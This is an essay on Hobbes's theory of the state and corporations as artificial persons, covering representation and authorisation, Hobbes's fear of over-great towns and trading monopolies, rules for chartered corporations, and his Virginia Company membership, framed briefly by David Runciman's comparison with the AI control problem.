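# Corporations, states and AI systems as artificial persons: Hobbes's fear of rival powers and its modern forms

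## What did Hobbes mean by an artificial person?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, which people build because it is stronger than any of them and can protect them. He feared other powerful bodies within the state, above all corporations, because people had built them on the same pattern and they could grow strong enough to weaken or dissolve the state. A corporation is a group that the law treats as one person, able to own property, owe debts and sue in its own name. In Hobbes's England, the word covered towns as well as trading companies. Hobbes's theory has recently attracted readers who worry about losing control of advanced artificial intelligence. The control problem, as they call it, is how to keep an agent doing what its makers want, and open to correction, when it is more capable than they are. In *The Handover*, the political theorist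 David Runciman (2023) argues that people have lived with a version of this problem for centuries, because states and corporations are also powerful artificial agents that nobody can be certain of controlling.

That comparison depends on what Hobbes thought a state was. He developed his theory of the state during the English Civil War, and the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, reads it as a reply to both sides. Royalist writers held that God gave kings their authority, so subjects had no more right to choose a king than to choose a father. On the Parliamentary side, Henry Parker argued in 1642 that the people, acting as one body, had set up the king by consent and could withdraw that consent. Hobbes agreed with Parker that lawful authority comes from consent, but he denied that the people were a single body before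 they had a government. Much of his theory of persons, actors and authors is meant to support that denial.

### The state as an automaton

In the Introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that nature is God's art and that human beings can imitate it so far as to make artificial animals. If life is only a motion of limbs that starts from within, then an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels like a watch, has a sort of artificial life, and a heart is a sort of spring. For Hobbes, the grandest automaton is the commonwealth, his usual word for the state.

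Hobbes then compares the state to a human body, part by part. Sovereignty, the supreme power in the state, is the soul, since it sets the whole body moving. Magistrates are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its work. The wealth of the members is the body's strength, counsellors are its memory, and equity and laws are "an artificial reason and will". The state's business is the people's safety. Sedition is sickness and civil war is death. Hobbes compares the agreements that first joined the parts together to God's words at the Creation, "Let us make man".

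Readers disagree about how much intelligence Hobbes gave the state. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of science George Dyson took Hobbes to be imagining a distributed intelligence, something like a brain made of people. Runciman quotes Dyson but argues that Hobbes gives the state motion and strength, never an intelligence of its own; Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than the people in them. Runciman seems right. Hobbes does mention an artificial "reason" on the first page of *Leviathan*, but he means the law, which people have to make and apply.

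Hobbes drew on the theatre and the law courts to explain how separate people can act as one. His comparison of the commonwealth to a body does not explain this, because the members of a commonwealth, unlike the wheels of a watch, have wills of their own and, in a civil war, use them against each other.

### Actors and authors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of somebody or something else that he represents. He is a natural person if they count as his own, and "a feigned or artificial person" if they count as another's. Hobbes traces the word to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask or disguise, which passed from the stage to the courts and then to anyone who speaks for another. He quotes Cicero, who described himself as bearing three persons at once: his own, his opponent's and the judge's. A person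 in this sense is a part that somebody plays. One human being can play several parts or, more usefully for Hobbes, a single part on behalf of thousands.

Whoever plays the part is the actor, or representative. If someone else owns the actor's words and deeds, the owner is the author, and the actor has authority. Hobbes models these terms on property. An author is to an action what an owner is to goods, and authority is a right to do an act, just as dominion is a right to possess a thing.

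Skinner traces the idea to the Roman law on ships and shops, under which an owner who appoints a captain or a manager becomes liable for what the appointee does on his behalf. If a captain orders sails in a foreign port, the shipowner owes the sailmaker the price, though the two have never met. In Hobbes's terms, the captain is the actor and the shipowner is the author, and the bargain binds the shipowner as if he had made it himself.

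A captain's bargain binds the man he acts for only as far as his commission extends. Hobbes warns that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk. If the authority is a pretence, the bargain binds the actor alone, "there being no author but himself". This gives Hobbes a test for telling representation from misrepresentation, which Skinner thinks may be his most original contribution to the theory of the state. The terms "author" and "authorise" do not occur in his earlier political works, *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642). Skinner adds that an author must answer for what his representative does, and must not interfere with it, because he has handed over his own right to do it.

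The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that acting through someone else is not acting. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, the master may lose just as much money as if he had paid it himself, but the servant is the one who acted. Skinner answers that Hobbes needs only a claim about ownership: the master has to answer for the payment as though he had made it. This reply works well for masters, who can answer for actions, but it is less obvious how it would work for something that cannot.

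Hobbes used the term "artificial person" in two ways. In the English *Leviathan* it means the representative, while in the later *De Homine* (1658) the artificial or fictional person is the party represented. Skinner takes the later usage to be Hobbes's considered view, partly because the earlier one would make kings artificial persons and leave states out. Calling states and corporations artificial persons follows the later usage.

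### The bridge

Hobbes lists bridges, along with churches and hospitals, among the things that a representative can stand for. Suppose the overseer of a bridge hires a mason to mend an arch. The bridge did not authorise the overseer, because inanimate things cannot be authors. His authority to keep it in repair came from whoever owns or governs it. When a shipowner gives orders to a captain, only two parties are involved, but here there are three, because the owner authorises the overseer to act for the bridge. By the time of *De Homine*, as Skinner reports, Hobbes was willing to add that an inanimate thing with a proper representative can own goods and go to court, so the bridge could have its own money to pay the mason.

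Hobbes says that a guardian can also act for children and madmen, though they can authorise nothing while they lack the use of reason. He extends this to the gods of the ancient pagans, who held property and rights through officers appointed by the state. "An idol is nothing", he writes, so the officers' authority came from the state. A thing does not have to think, or even exist, to have a representative, but somebody must have the right to appoint one.

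Hobbes adds that nobody can represent a bridge before there is some civil government. He gives the reason only briefly, but it follows from what he writes about property in chapter 18. Without a sovereign everyone has a right to everything, so no one owns the bridge and no one can appoint its overseer. Guardians also need a civil government before they can represent anyone, because he claims there is no dominion over persons before then.

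### From a crowd to a commonwealth

Representing a state cannot require that a state already exist. Hobbes avoids this problem by starting from people, who, unlike bridges, can be authors. A crowd, or "multitude", is by nature many, but it becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with each member's consent. The person is one because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented", so the members need not agree about anything except their representation. Each member owns whatever the representative does within the authority they have given, which may be unlimited.

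An assembly, like a king, can be a representative, provided that it can speak with one voice. Hobbes explains majority rule by saying that opposing votes cancel out. If seven members vote for a measure and four against, the four noes cancel four of the ayes, and the remaining three ayes are the assembly's only voice. A tie often leaves it with no voice. He thinks an assembly in which each member can veto all the rest is no representative at all, and is hopeless at running a war.

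Lawyers already knew groups of this sort as corporations, which the sovereign created and limited by charter (Hobbes calls such grants "letters"). In *The Elements of Law*, in a passage Skinner quotes, Hobbes remarked that charters declared corporations to be persons in law, but that no one had noticed the same was true of the commonwealth. He was applying to the commonwealth a form that people knew from the towns and companies it chartered.

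Chapter 17 explains why anyone would agree to this. People want to stay alive, and promises will not protect them, since covenants without the sword "are but words". Hobbes argues that a small alliance will not protect them either, because a few extra men on the other side can overwhelm it. A large crowd without common direction starts fighting itself once the enemy is gone. Bees and ants can live together without a government, he says, because each one's private good is the same as the common good and, unlike people, they do not compete for honour or think themselves wiser than whoever is in charge.

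Each person covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself to the same man or assembly, and to authorise all that this man or assembly does, on condition that the others do likewise. Hobbes presents this as if every man should say it to every man. Mónica Brito Vieira, in *Making Up and Making Real*, takes the "as if" to mean that he offers the covenant as something for people to imagine rather than as a historical event, so that they understand what they owe each other and go on acting accordingly. On her reading, the state is real for as long as they do.

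The covenant creates the commonwealth. The man or assembly who represents it is the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject. The sovereign is not a party to the covenant. Hobbes reasons that he could not have contracted with the people as a whole, because they were not yet a whole, and that separate contracts with each of them would be void once he held power, because anything they complained of would be their own act. The author's duty not to interfere therefore binds subjects tightly, since a subject who accuses the sovereign of injuring him is accusing himself. Those who voted for someone else are bound too.

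Readers often confuse the people, the sovereign and the state. The example of the bridge helps to distinguish them.

| | The bridge | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | its owner | each member of the multitude |
| Who acts | the overseer | the sovereign |
| In whose name | the bridge | the state |

Before the covenant, the people are only separate individuals. The sovereign is a human being or an assembly that holds an office, and the state is the person in whose name the sovereign acts. Skinner complains that even good commentators take the "one person" that the covenant creates to be the sovereign, though he admits that Hobbes himself once slips into calling the sovereign the person of the commonwealth.

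Once he has separated the parts, Hobbes can answer Parker. Parliamentarians often argued that a king was greater than each of his subjects but less than all of them together. Hobbes replies that this is absurd on either reading of "all together". If the phrase means every individual, it means no more than "each". If it means all the subjects as one person, that person's only power is the power the king exercises in its name.

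A bridge and a state differ in two ways that the table does not show. A bridge without an overseer is still a heap of stone, whereas a state without a sovereign is, in a phrase that Skinner quotes, "but a word". A bridge also has an owner under the law of property, whereas Skinner explains the multitude's right to appoint a representative for the state by comparing them to a mother in the state of nature, who has dominion over her child because she brought it into the world. Hobbes does give mothers that dominion, but he also says in chapter 16 that there is no dominion over persons before civil government, and he does not seem to have reconciled the two claims.

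Hobbes also allows that a state can begin by conquest, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives. Skinner points out that Hobbes never makes clear whether their submission creates a person of the state in the same way.

### Can the state itself act?

Everyone in the debate over Hobbes's state agrees that it can act only through a sovereign. They disagree about what it means to say that the state, and not only the sovereign, has acted. Hobbes's definition of a person leaves two possibilities, because it allows one party's words and actions to be attributed to another "truly or by fiction".

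In 1999 Skinner argued that acts are "truly" attributed to the state. He classed the state among what he called purely artificial persons, which can authorise nothing and can act only through a representative, but whose representative's acts really count as theirs. When a sovereign makes a law, Skinner insisted, the state has literally made a law. He kept "by fiction" for characters on the stage. When an actor playing Agamemnon gives an order, the audience does not suppose that Agamemnon has given one.

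The English text is awkward for Skinner because Hobbes introduces the bridge as an example of how few things are "incapable of being represented by fiction", which puts bridges in the same category as Agamemnon. Skinner called the phrase misleading and pointed to the Latin edition of 1668, where Hobbes rewrote the passage to say that few things are incapable of being persons. Runciman had argued in a 1997 book that the state is a person by fiction, and he defended that view in a reply to Skinner in 2000. He described the state as "a person by fiction, but also a person in the real world". *Poznámka 51*, a Czech note on the exchange, describes this wording as more precise than Skinner's.

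Brito Vieira argues that fiction, for Hobbes, means knowingly treating one thing as though it were another, which need not involve falsehood. People can build a great deal on such fictions. They arrange their lives around the future, for example, which Hobbes calls a fiction of the mind. She also reports that Skinner adopts Runciman's view in *From Humanism to Hobbes* (2018), so the two main disputants now agree, though many others do not. Johan Olsthoorn's *Leviathan Inc* (2021) argues that the "by fiction" reading misconstrues the theory, and traces how Hobbes changed his conception of a person from one book to the next. Marko Simendić's *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth* (2018) observes that *Leviathan* compares the commonwealth to an artificial man or an artificial god but never to an artificial person, and that the commonwealth also includes the flesh-and-blood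 multitude. He has a point about the vocabulary, although Hobbes's formal definition in chapter 17 does make the commonwealth "one person".

The two accounts explain a state's debt differently. Suppose that a king borrows money for a war and then dies. On Skinner's 1999 account, the state borrowed the money. The king only held an office, and his successor now speaks for the same debtor. On the fictional account, the successor also has to pay, because everyone must go on treating the state as the borrower. The creditor will not notice any difference, but on this account no entity over and above the king and his subjects made a promise. The debt continues because people share a practice of acting as if one had.

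In *Reply to Critics*, Sean Fleming, who has built a theory of state responsibility on Hobbes, follows Runciman in holding that the state is represented by fiction, like a bridge or an idol. He counts it an advantage that his theory needs no corporate wills or intentions. His article *The two faces of personhood* argues that Hobbes's state is a character and not an actor, so it is a mistake to call it a corporate agent, a group that acts in its own right. Rilla replies in *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash* that a sovereign assembly, at least, is an agent and can truly speak and act for the state. That seems correct, but it doesn't make the state itself an agent.

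*Crignon on Leviathan on a Leash* questions, in effect, whether we need the concept of the state at all. It argues that in Hobbes the sovereign owns whatever a state supposedly does abroad, so we might as well attribute those actions to the government. On this view, a king's creditors might have no one to collect from after his death. The argument also overlooks the subjects, since Hobbes makes every subject an owner of what the sovereign does. Skinner himself concludes at one point that the acts of the state are simply the acts of its individual members. The war loan could therefore belong to the king who signed for it, the state in whose name he signed, or the subjects who authorised him.

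Skinner replied to Feinberg that to own an act is to answer for it. By that standard the state looks like the weakest of the three, since it can answer only with its subjects' money and strength, and only when a sovereign calls on them. This dependence favours the fictional reading. It also bears on Runciman's use of Hobbes in 2023, when he calls the state an artificial agent whose actions have consequences on a superhuman scale. *Leviathan* certainly describes that scale, but every decision of the state described in chapters 16 and 17 is made by a human being or an assembly of human beings.

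## Why did Hobbes think corporations could endanger the state?

A state can act only with its subjects' money and strength, so Hobbes worried about anything inside it that might get hold of them first. He collected these worries in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, which is about what weakens or dissolves a commonwealth. He begins by arguing that a well-made commonwealth could last as long as mankind, and that when one collapses from within, people are at fault as its "makers and orderers", not as the material it is made of.

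The rest of the chapter lists diseases of the state, most of which Hobbes matches to a human illness. He calls some "of the greatest and most present danger" and others "not so great", and he puts corporations in the second group. The greatest diseases are mistakes of design or belief. A king may settle for less power than he needs, as Hobbes thinks William the Conqueror did when he swore to respect the liberty of the Church. Subjects may believe that their consciences rank above the law. The clergy may set up a spiritual authority beside the civil one, which Hobbes compares to epilepsy. A constitution may also give one party the power to raise money and another the command of the army, and require the consent of a third to make laws. Hobbes's closest comparison for this was a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side.

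The lesser diseases have more to do with money, popularity and size. Subjects may withhold taxes until war is near because they think their property is theirs even against the sovereign. Wealth may collect in too few hands, or an ambitious man may win over an army, as Julius Caesar did. A town may grow too big, or there may be too many corporations. Anyone who cites Hobbes to warn about corporate power should acknowledge that he counted it among the lesser dangers.

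### Three dangers

This list and the chapters around it describe three ways a body within the state can harm the state: rival armed force, divided obedience and a drained treasury. Hobbes does not group them himself, but it is convenient to call them Hobbes's three dangers.

Hobbes considers a town too great when it can raise both the men and the money for a large army within its own bounds, even if its people have not rebelled and do not want to. He argues in chapter 18 that command of the militia makes a man sovereign "without other institution", so whoever commanded the town's army would already have the main power that makes a king sovereign. He applies the same rule to private households in chapter 22. A man who keeps more servants than his estate and business require is guilty of faction, because the state already protects him and he does not need a force of his own.

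Hobbes's main example of divided obedience is the Church. If the civil power declares what is law and the clergy declare what is sin, every subject has two masters, and Hobbes thinks nobody can obey both. The same problem could arise with a corporation. In chapter 22 he argues that a sovereign who let another representative act without limit for a group of subjects would have given up governing them. Armed force makes divided obedience more likely because, in Hobbes's view, people owe obedience in return for protection and will turn to whoever can provide it. A town with its own army could offer its inhabitants the protection for which they had obeyed the king.

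Hobbes saw a danger to the treasury when the state's money left its proper course and gathered in a few private hands "by monopolies or by farms of the public revenues". He compared this to pleurisy, in which, as he understood it, blood gets into the membrane of the breast and inflames it. The crown farmed a tax by selling the right to collect it. If a contractor pays the crown £10,000 for the right to collect customs worth £14,000, the crown gets its money early and without trouble, but £4,000 never reaches it. A monopoly similarly lets a private person profit from a right that only the sovereign can grant.

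A sovereign who has become weaker than one of his subjects may try to buy that subject off. In chapter 28, Hobbes calls such payments "sacrifices" made out of fear, not rewards, and says they encourage the subject to extort more.

### Did the worms include trading companies?

Immediately after discussing the over-great town, Hobbes mentions "the great number of corporations", which he calls lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater, like worms in a man's entrails. He is worried by the number of corporations rather than their size, which was his concern about the town. He does not say here that a corporation could raise an army. Hein Jessen (2012) writes in *The State of the Company* that corporations would become dangerous for Hobbes if they could furnish their own army, but this extends to corporations in general a point that Hobbes made only about a town.

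The Latin *Leviathan* makes the modern reading even harder to defend. In it, Hobbes calls the worms *oppidorum incorporatum multitudo*, a multitude of incorporated towns, but calls the merchant companies of chapter 22 *systema mercatorum*. Hein Jessen, who takes the Latin from Runciman's 1997 book, agrees that Hobbes was referring directly to the great city corporations, above all London. However, he allows that Hobbes may also have meant companies, because the English text mentions corporations in addition to the town, and because Hobbes elsewhere uses "corporation" for a body of merchants.

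The Latin edition appeared seventeen years after the English one, so it cannot prove what Hobbes had in mind in 1651. But the wording is his own, and it fits a sentence that begins with a town. The worms therefore probably stand for places like London and its smaller neighbours, and applying the passage to trading companies is an inference. Companies do appear separately in chapter 29, as holders of monopolies, in the passage on pleurisy.

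### The argument from likeness

The inference might still be a good one, if Hobbes's reasons for fearing incorporated towns apply to any corporation. He never sets these reasons out as a single argument, but they can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A corporation has the same form as a state, since both are groups that a common representative makes into one person.
2. Only limits set from outside make a corporation less than a state.
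3. A body free of such limits judges for itself what its safety requires.
4. Independent judges with force at their command are in a state of war.
5. Therefore, a corporation that has force and has escaped its limits is in a state of war with the state around it.

Hobbes counts an armed truce as war. He says that people who are ready to take up arms over an opinion have only "a cessation of arms for fear of one another".

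*Leviathan* amply supports the claim that corporations and states share a form. In chapter 22 Hobbes calls any group with a common interest or business a "system", and the commonwealth is the kind of system that has a representative and is subject to no one else. A college is also a system with a representative, and according to Hobbes a company of thieves or beggars can be one too. The shared form therefore explains how a corporation could take over the work of a state, but not which corporations are strong enough to try.

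The second premise is the weakest. Hobbes supports it with the remark that "power unlimited is absolute sovereignty", which is plausible if "power" means a right to act for others but false if it means strength. A small guild with no legal limits would still be weak, because it would lack soldiers, land and people willing to obey it. Limits in a charter matter most for a body that already has these things or could get them. The argument therefore needs force as a separate condition, which is why Hobbes mentions an army when he discusses the over-great town.

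It is also doubtful whether a corporation judges for itself as a person does. In the state of nature, people decide how to protect themselves because they have lives to lose, and Hobbes thinks no covenant can take this right away. A corporation has no such life. Hobbes does describe the loss of its charter as capital punishment, but its members can survive that and remain subjects of the state. They might, however, have fortunes to protect or have committed crimes for which they could hang. They would then have their own reasons to make the corporation resist, so the premise may be true in practice even if the corporation itself has no right of self-preservation.

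Hobbes's usual example of independent judges in a state of war is kings, who face each other like gladiators because no one stands above them. Yet he also says that leagues between commonwealths are lawful, and even profitable, while they last. A trading company would have particular reasons to keep the peace, since it needs courts to enforce its debts and a harbour for its ships. Hobbes could reply that a league holds only until one side has just cause to distrust the other, and that two armed bodies in one country will have more causes for distrust than two kingdoms with a sea between them. This reply seems good for a town with an army, but it is much less convincing for a company that has only money. Hobbes's complaint about companies was a different one.

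### The double monopoly

In chapter 22, Hobbes asks why merchants, who are free to trade as they please, would form a corporation. Few merchants can fill a ship alone, but he points out that they could share one without becoming a body politic. He concludes that they incorporate to increase their profits by "sole buying, and sole selling". If the sovereign gives one company all the trade with a foreign country, the company has what Hobbes calls a double monopoly. At home, it is the only buyer of goods for export to that country and the only seller of goods imported from it. Abroad, it is the only seller of English goods and the only buyer of goods for England.

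Some invented prices show how it works. English merchants ship cloth to a foreign port and return with wine. For simplicity, freight costs nothing and the amount of trade stays the same.

| | Competing merchants | One company |
|---|---|---|
| English weaver receives, per bale of cloth | £10 | £8 |
| Foreign customer pays, per bale of cloth | £13 | £15 |
| Foreign grower receives, per barrel of wine | £5 | £4 |
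| English drinker pays, per barrel of wine | £7 | £10 |

On one bale and one barrel together, the traders' margin rises from £5 to £13. The weaver and the drinker supply £5 of the increase, and the foreigners supply £3. Hobbes objects to the £5, but he thinks such companies would be "very profitable for a Commonwealth" if their members acted as one body abroad and competed with each other at home. England would then keep the £3, and its own people would not be overcharged.

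These prices could keep weavers poor without endangering the state. The danger comes when a few private individuals hold on to the £13 and the sovereign needs it for a war. Hein Jessen argues that Hobbes's objection to monopolies was political before it was economic, because a company that controlled enough of the state's revenue could become independent of it. He adds that seventeenth-century critics of the trading companies mostly attacked their monopolies rather than their rights to wage war and make laws, which look much more alarming today. Hobbes seems to have had the same priorities, since he associated armies with towns and hoards of money with companies, though the East India Company would later have both.

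### Which companies did he mean?

Hobbes's England had two main kinds of trading company. A regulated company, such as the Merchant Adventurers, admitted professional merchants for a fee and set rules for their trade, but each member traded with his own money and at his own risk. In a joint-stock company, investors pooled their capital and the company did the trading. They did not have to be merchants, and they could sell their shares.

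Bauer (2024), in *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company*, argues that Hobbes is attacking regulated companies in chapter 22. The merchants Hobbes describes have "no common stock" beyond what each contributes towards ships and crews. Hobbes also holds every member liable for the whole of any debt the company owes to an outsider, which is hard to reconcile with the limited liability that Hein Jessen ascribes to joint-stock companies.

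The difference mattered a great deal in the politics of the 1620s. London's leading merchants controlled the regulated companies, while many of the gentry in Parliament preferred joint-stock ones, and each side accused the other of monopoly. Edwin Sandys, a leader of the parliamentary side, thought a monopoly was a privilege that kept other people out. By this test, a sole right to import tobacco was a monopoly if one merchant, Thomas Roe, held it, but not if a joint-stock company did, because anyone who wanted to trade could buy a share. Edward Misselden, who wrote on trade and sided with the City merchants, thought a monopoly was control over prices. He accused the joint-stock companies of it because they bought and sold as one person, whereas the members of a regulated company bargained separately.

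Bauer places Hobbes, who had belonged to the Virginia Company with Sandys, on Sandys's side. Bauer is probably right about which companies Hobbes had in mind, but Hobbes's reasoning is closer to Misselden's. The double monopoly works only if the company buys and sells as a single body. If its members trade separately, the weaver can make them compete for his cloth, and its price need not fall to £8. Hobbes's argument would therefore apply better to a joint-stock company with a sole right to trade than to the regulated companies he seems to have been criticizing. Bauer concedes that Hobbes blurs the distinction between the two kinds of company.

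Bauer concludes that Hobbes distrusted both the abuse of monopolies and their absence. He reports that in *Behemoth*, Hobbes's later narrative of the civil wars from 1637 to 1660, Hobbes treats the Long Parliament's abolition of all monopolies as a fatal error that left the kingdom "without money". Bauer also argues that Hobbes was unlikely to agree with the Levellers, radicals who wanted to abolish monopolies, but this is weaker evidence, since people often share some opinions with their opponents.

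The two books are easier to reconcile if Hobbes judged a monopoly by where its money went. The crown used monopolies to raise revenue and to control whole branches of trade, so abolishing them could leave the treasury short of money. A monopoly that left too much with the merchants could do the same. Hobbes did think that the price of exports and imports under a double monopoly was "ill for the people" at home, but he thought it worse for the sovereign to have an empty treasury than for people to be overcharged for wine.

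### London in the civil war

In *Behemoth*, Hobbes counts London and the other great trading towns among the causes of the civil war. In a passage quoted by Hein Jessen, he says that they admired how the Low Countries had prospered after revolting against the King of Spain, and supposed that a similar change of government would make them prosper too. Hobbes had made the same point earlier, in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he says that many men were content to see the troubles in England because they thought they needed only a new form of government to grow rich.

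London combined all three dangers when it supported Parliament in the war. Parliament could draw on the city's men and money for its army, citizens who obeyed Parliament no longer obeyed the king, and the king could not reach their wealth. If Hobbes had one place in mind when he wrote about a town that could supply a great army, it was surely London.

Even so, London does not quite fit the argument from likeness. On that argument, a corporation free of its limits should declare itself a commonwealth and fight the king on its own account, but London backed an assembly that already claimed a share of the sovereign's power. Hobbes ranks divided sovereignty among the greatest diseases of a state and the over-great town among the lesser ones. The war suggests a reason for this ranking, although he does not give it. When a king commands the army and an assembly controls the taxes, each needs allies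 against the other, and a rich town can decide which wins. A king who held both powers would still have had to worry about London, but Londoners would have had no rival government to support.

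## How did Hobbes think the state should control its corporations?

Hobbes thought the sovereign should control corporations rather than abolish them. At the end of chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he compares lawful groups to the muscles of a body and unlawful ones to boils and abscesses. A state could do very little without its lawful groups, so the sovereign has to keep them at work without letting any of them become a second sovereign. Most of the chapter sets out rules for doing this, covering which groups may exist, how much their representatives may do, and who answers for it when a representative does more.

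### Sorting the groups

Hobbes begins by sorting the groups he calls "systems". A system is regular if it has a representative, whether one man or an assembly, and irregular if it has none. Commonwealths are the only independent regular systems, and the rest are subordinate to a sovereign. A subordinate system is political if the sovereign created it, and private if subjects set it up themselves or a foreign power authorised it. Private and irregular systems can be lawful or unlawful.

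| Kind of system | Has a representative? | Hobbes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | a commonwealth |
| Subordinate and political | yes | a town, a university, a company of merchants |
| Subordinate and private, lawful | yes | a family under its father |
| Subordinate and private, unlawful | yes | a corporation of thieves or beggars |
| Irregular, lawful | no | people gathering at a market |
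| Irregular, unlawful | no | a faction or a tumult |

The merchants and the thieves both have a representative and a trade, and Hobbes calls both corporations, but only the merchants have the sovereign's authority. Hobbes holds that a foreign king's authority counts only as private authority inside another state, so it could not replace the sovereign's. His example is a group of men who unite under a foreign power to spread doctrines and build a party against the commonwealth. He probably had Catholic missionaries in mind.

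Hobbes also includes something very like Parliament among the political systems. If a sovereign orders the towns to send deputies to inform and advise him, the deputies are a body politic, but only while they meet and only for the matters the sovereign puts to them. The body is dissolved once the sovereign declares that there is nothing more to debate. If the deputies represented the people without limit, the people would have two sovereigns.

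### Charters and laws

Hobbes limits the power of a corporation's representative by the corporation's charter and by the general law. Corporations differ so much in their business, and in when and where they may do it, that nobody could remember the limits of each, so the sovereign must set them out in a sealed written charter that people can read. No charter can provide for everything, and where it gives no rule the representative must keep to the same laws as any other subject. The representative of a commonwealth always has wider powers and needs no charter, because only the unwritten law of nature limits him.

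Limits are necessary because the sovereign already represents all his subjects in everything. Anyone else can represent some of them only as far as he permits. If a careless clerk drafted a charter allowing a mayor to govern the townspeople in all things, the mayor could, read literally, tax them, raise troops and hear their appeals, leaving the king no part in governing them. Hobbes takes such wording as a sign of "error and misreckoning", unless the king has plainly released the townspeople from their subjection. In a passage of chapter 24 that Hein Jessen quotes, Hobbes says that a settled colony may become a commonwealth if its sovereign discharges it, and that otherwise its rights depend wholly on the letters authorising it.

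This way of reading charters protects a king from bad drafting, but it works only if the mayor accepts the ruling of the king's judges.

Hobbes reasons that when a corporation's representative keeps within his charter, every member is an author of what he does, because the act is the sovereign's own and every subject has authorised the sovereign's acts. This proves more than Hobbes needs, because it makes subjects outside the corporation authors of the act too. If the charter permits a company with a double monopoly to pay the weaver only £8 for his cloth, the weaver is an author of that price. He can no more accuse the company of injuring him than he can accuse the king, and can only hope that the king will change the charter. Hobbes does not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from his argument.

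### Who answers for an unauthorised act?

A representative who exceeds his limits acts without authority. Hobbes thought the consequences depend on whether the representative is one man or an assembly.

Suppose a company has a charter to buy furs, and its governor orders an attack on a foreign ship. For Hobbes, the attack is the governor's act alone, because outside the charter and the law he "representeth no man's person, but his own". Hein Jessen points out that the governor then faces the sovereign as a private individual, so the sovereign can punish him physically.

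Now suppose the company has an assembly of ten instead, and it votes for the attack by six to four. Hobbes counts the attack as the act of the assembly, because a majority voted for it, and also as the act of each of the six. The four are innocent, as is any member who was absent and did not vote by proxy. The sovereign can also punish the assembly itself, but only in ways that an artificial body can suffer. He can dissolve it or take away its charter, which for such a body is death. He can fine it if it has a common stock in which the innocent members own no part. He cannot impose corporal penalties on it, because bodies politic are by nature exempt from them.

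If the governor orders the attack, the company keeps its charter and its money, even if the members profit from it. If the assembly orders it, the company could lose both. This gives members who want something illegal done a reason to prefer a governor who doesn't ask them first. Hobbes may have thought the threat of hanging would restrain the governor.

Hobbes also protects innocent members more carefully from fines than from dissolution. He thinks merely belonging to a company that commits a crime is no crime, since the state itself set the company up. Yet if the sovereign dissolves the company, the four who voted against the attack lose their trade along with the other six. Hobbes could reply that the members never had a right to keep the charter. Hein Jessen compares the sovereign's control over corporations with his control over land, which Hobbes thinks a subject can hold against other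 subjects but not against the sovereign. But money is property too, so this reply would also let the sovereign fine innocent members.

### Debts and protests

Liability for debts also depends mostly on who voted for them. If a governor borrows £1,000 from an outsider, he owes it himself and must repay it from the common stock or, if there is none, from his own estate. Hobbes says that no charter could let him make the members pay, because a man who could charge them for whatever he chose to borrow would be their sovereign.

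If an assembly of ten borrows the £1,000 by six votes to four, the lender can demand the full amount from any of the six who voted for the loan, but nothing from the four who voted against it. A member who lends to his own company can recover his money only from the common stock. Hobbes reasons that making the loan counts as a vote for it, even if the member opposed it in the assembly, so he is both borrower and lender. If the stock is empty, he cannot recover the money, and Hobbes blames the loss on the member's own folly.

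Hobbes therefore thinks it sometimes "not only lawful, but expedient" for a member to protest openly against a decision and have his dissent recorded. Otherwise, he may have to repay a loan he opposed or answer for other men's crimes. Nobody may do this in a sovereign assembly, because protesting there would deny the assembly's sovereignty. A subject also has no need to clear himself of its acts, because its command justifies them as far as he is concerned.

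Hobbes applies a harsher rule to merchants. Each of them owes an outsider the whole of the company's debt, because an outsider cannot know the company's private laws. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about assemblies in general, since a merchant who had protested against a loan would owe as much as those who voted for it. The rule gives merchants a strong reason to watch one another, and Hobbes makes this possible by saying that everyone who has put money into the company should be able to attend its assembly and see its accounts.

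Hobbes does not let corporations judge their own disputes with their members. A corporation is a subject of the sovereign, just as its members are, so a member who thinks it has wronged him can take the matter to the sovereign's judges. If a member owes the corporation money, it can sue him, but only the commonwealth can seize his goods or imprison him.

### Retinues, factions and crowds

A group without a representative has no charter to break, and Hobbes treats it with suspicion. The commonwealth is already a league of all its subjects for their mutual defence, so he considers any further league among them unnecessary and presumes that most subjects who form one mean harm. He bans oversized private retinues for the same reason, and he also condemns families that fight feuds with their own men. He considers parties in religion and politics unjust too, because they take the sword out of the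 sovereign's hand.

Hobbes holds that a crowd is lawful if it has an obvious and harmless purpose. A thousand people may join in a petition, but if a thousand come to deliver it they are a tumult, since one or two would be enough. A crowd becomes unlawful when the officers present cannot suppress it and bring it to justice, rather than at a fixed number.

Hobbes is more relaxed about money. Where the sovereign is an assembly, he says a group of its members may not meet separately to plan how to steer the rest. But a man whose private business is before the assembly may make as many friends there as he can, and may even pay them, unless a law expressly forbids it. Hobbes excuses him because in some cases "justice cannot be had without money". The same excuse would seem to cover a company that paid members of the assembly to renew its monopoly. That would be capture, which means getting a state's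 decisions to serve one's own ends from within, and a company could do this without going beyond its charter.

### Hobbes in the Virginia Company

Nearly thirty years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes had watched a king try to control two corporations. On 19 June 1622, his employer and former pupil, William Cavendish, transferred to him a share in the Virginia Company, which was establishing the English colony there. The historian Noel Malcolm brought the transfer to light in *Hobbes, Sandys, and the Virginia Company* (1981), and counted thirty-seven meetings that Hobbes attended before the company's last meeting in June 1624. Malcolm counted some joint meetings of two companies twice, and without the duplicates the total is about thirty. But Hobbes may have attended many more, because, as Bauer observes, the clerks usually ended their lists with a phrase such as "with divers others", and left out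 men whom the minutes record as speaking.

The joint meetings were with the Somers Islands Company, which was colonizing Bermuda. According to Craven's *The Virginia Company Of London, 1606-1624*, the investors in Bermuda bought the islands from the Virginia Company for £2,000 in 1612 and obtained their own charter in 1615, but the two companies had largely the same members and often met almost as one body.

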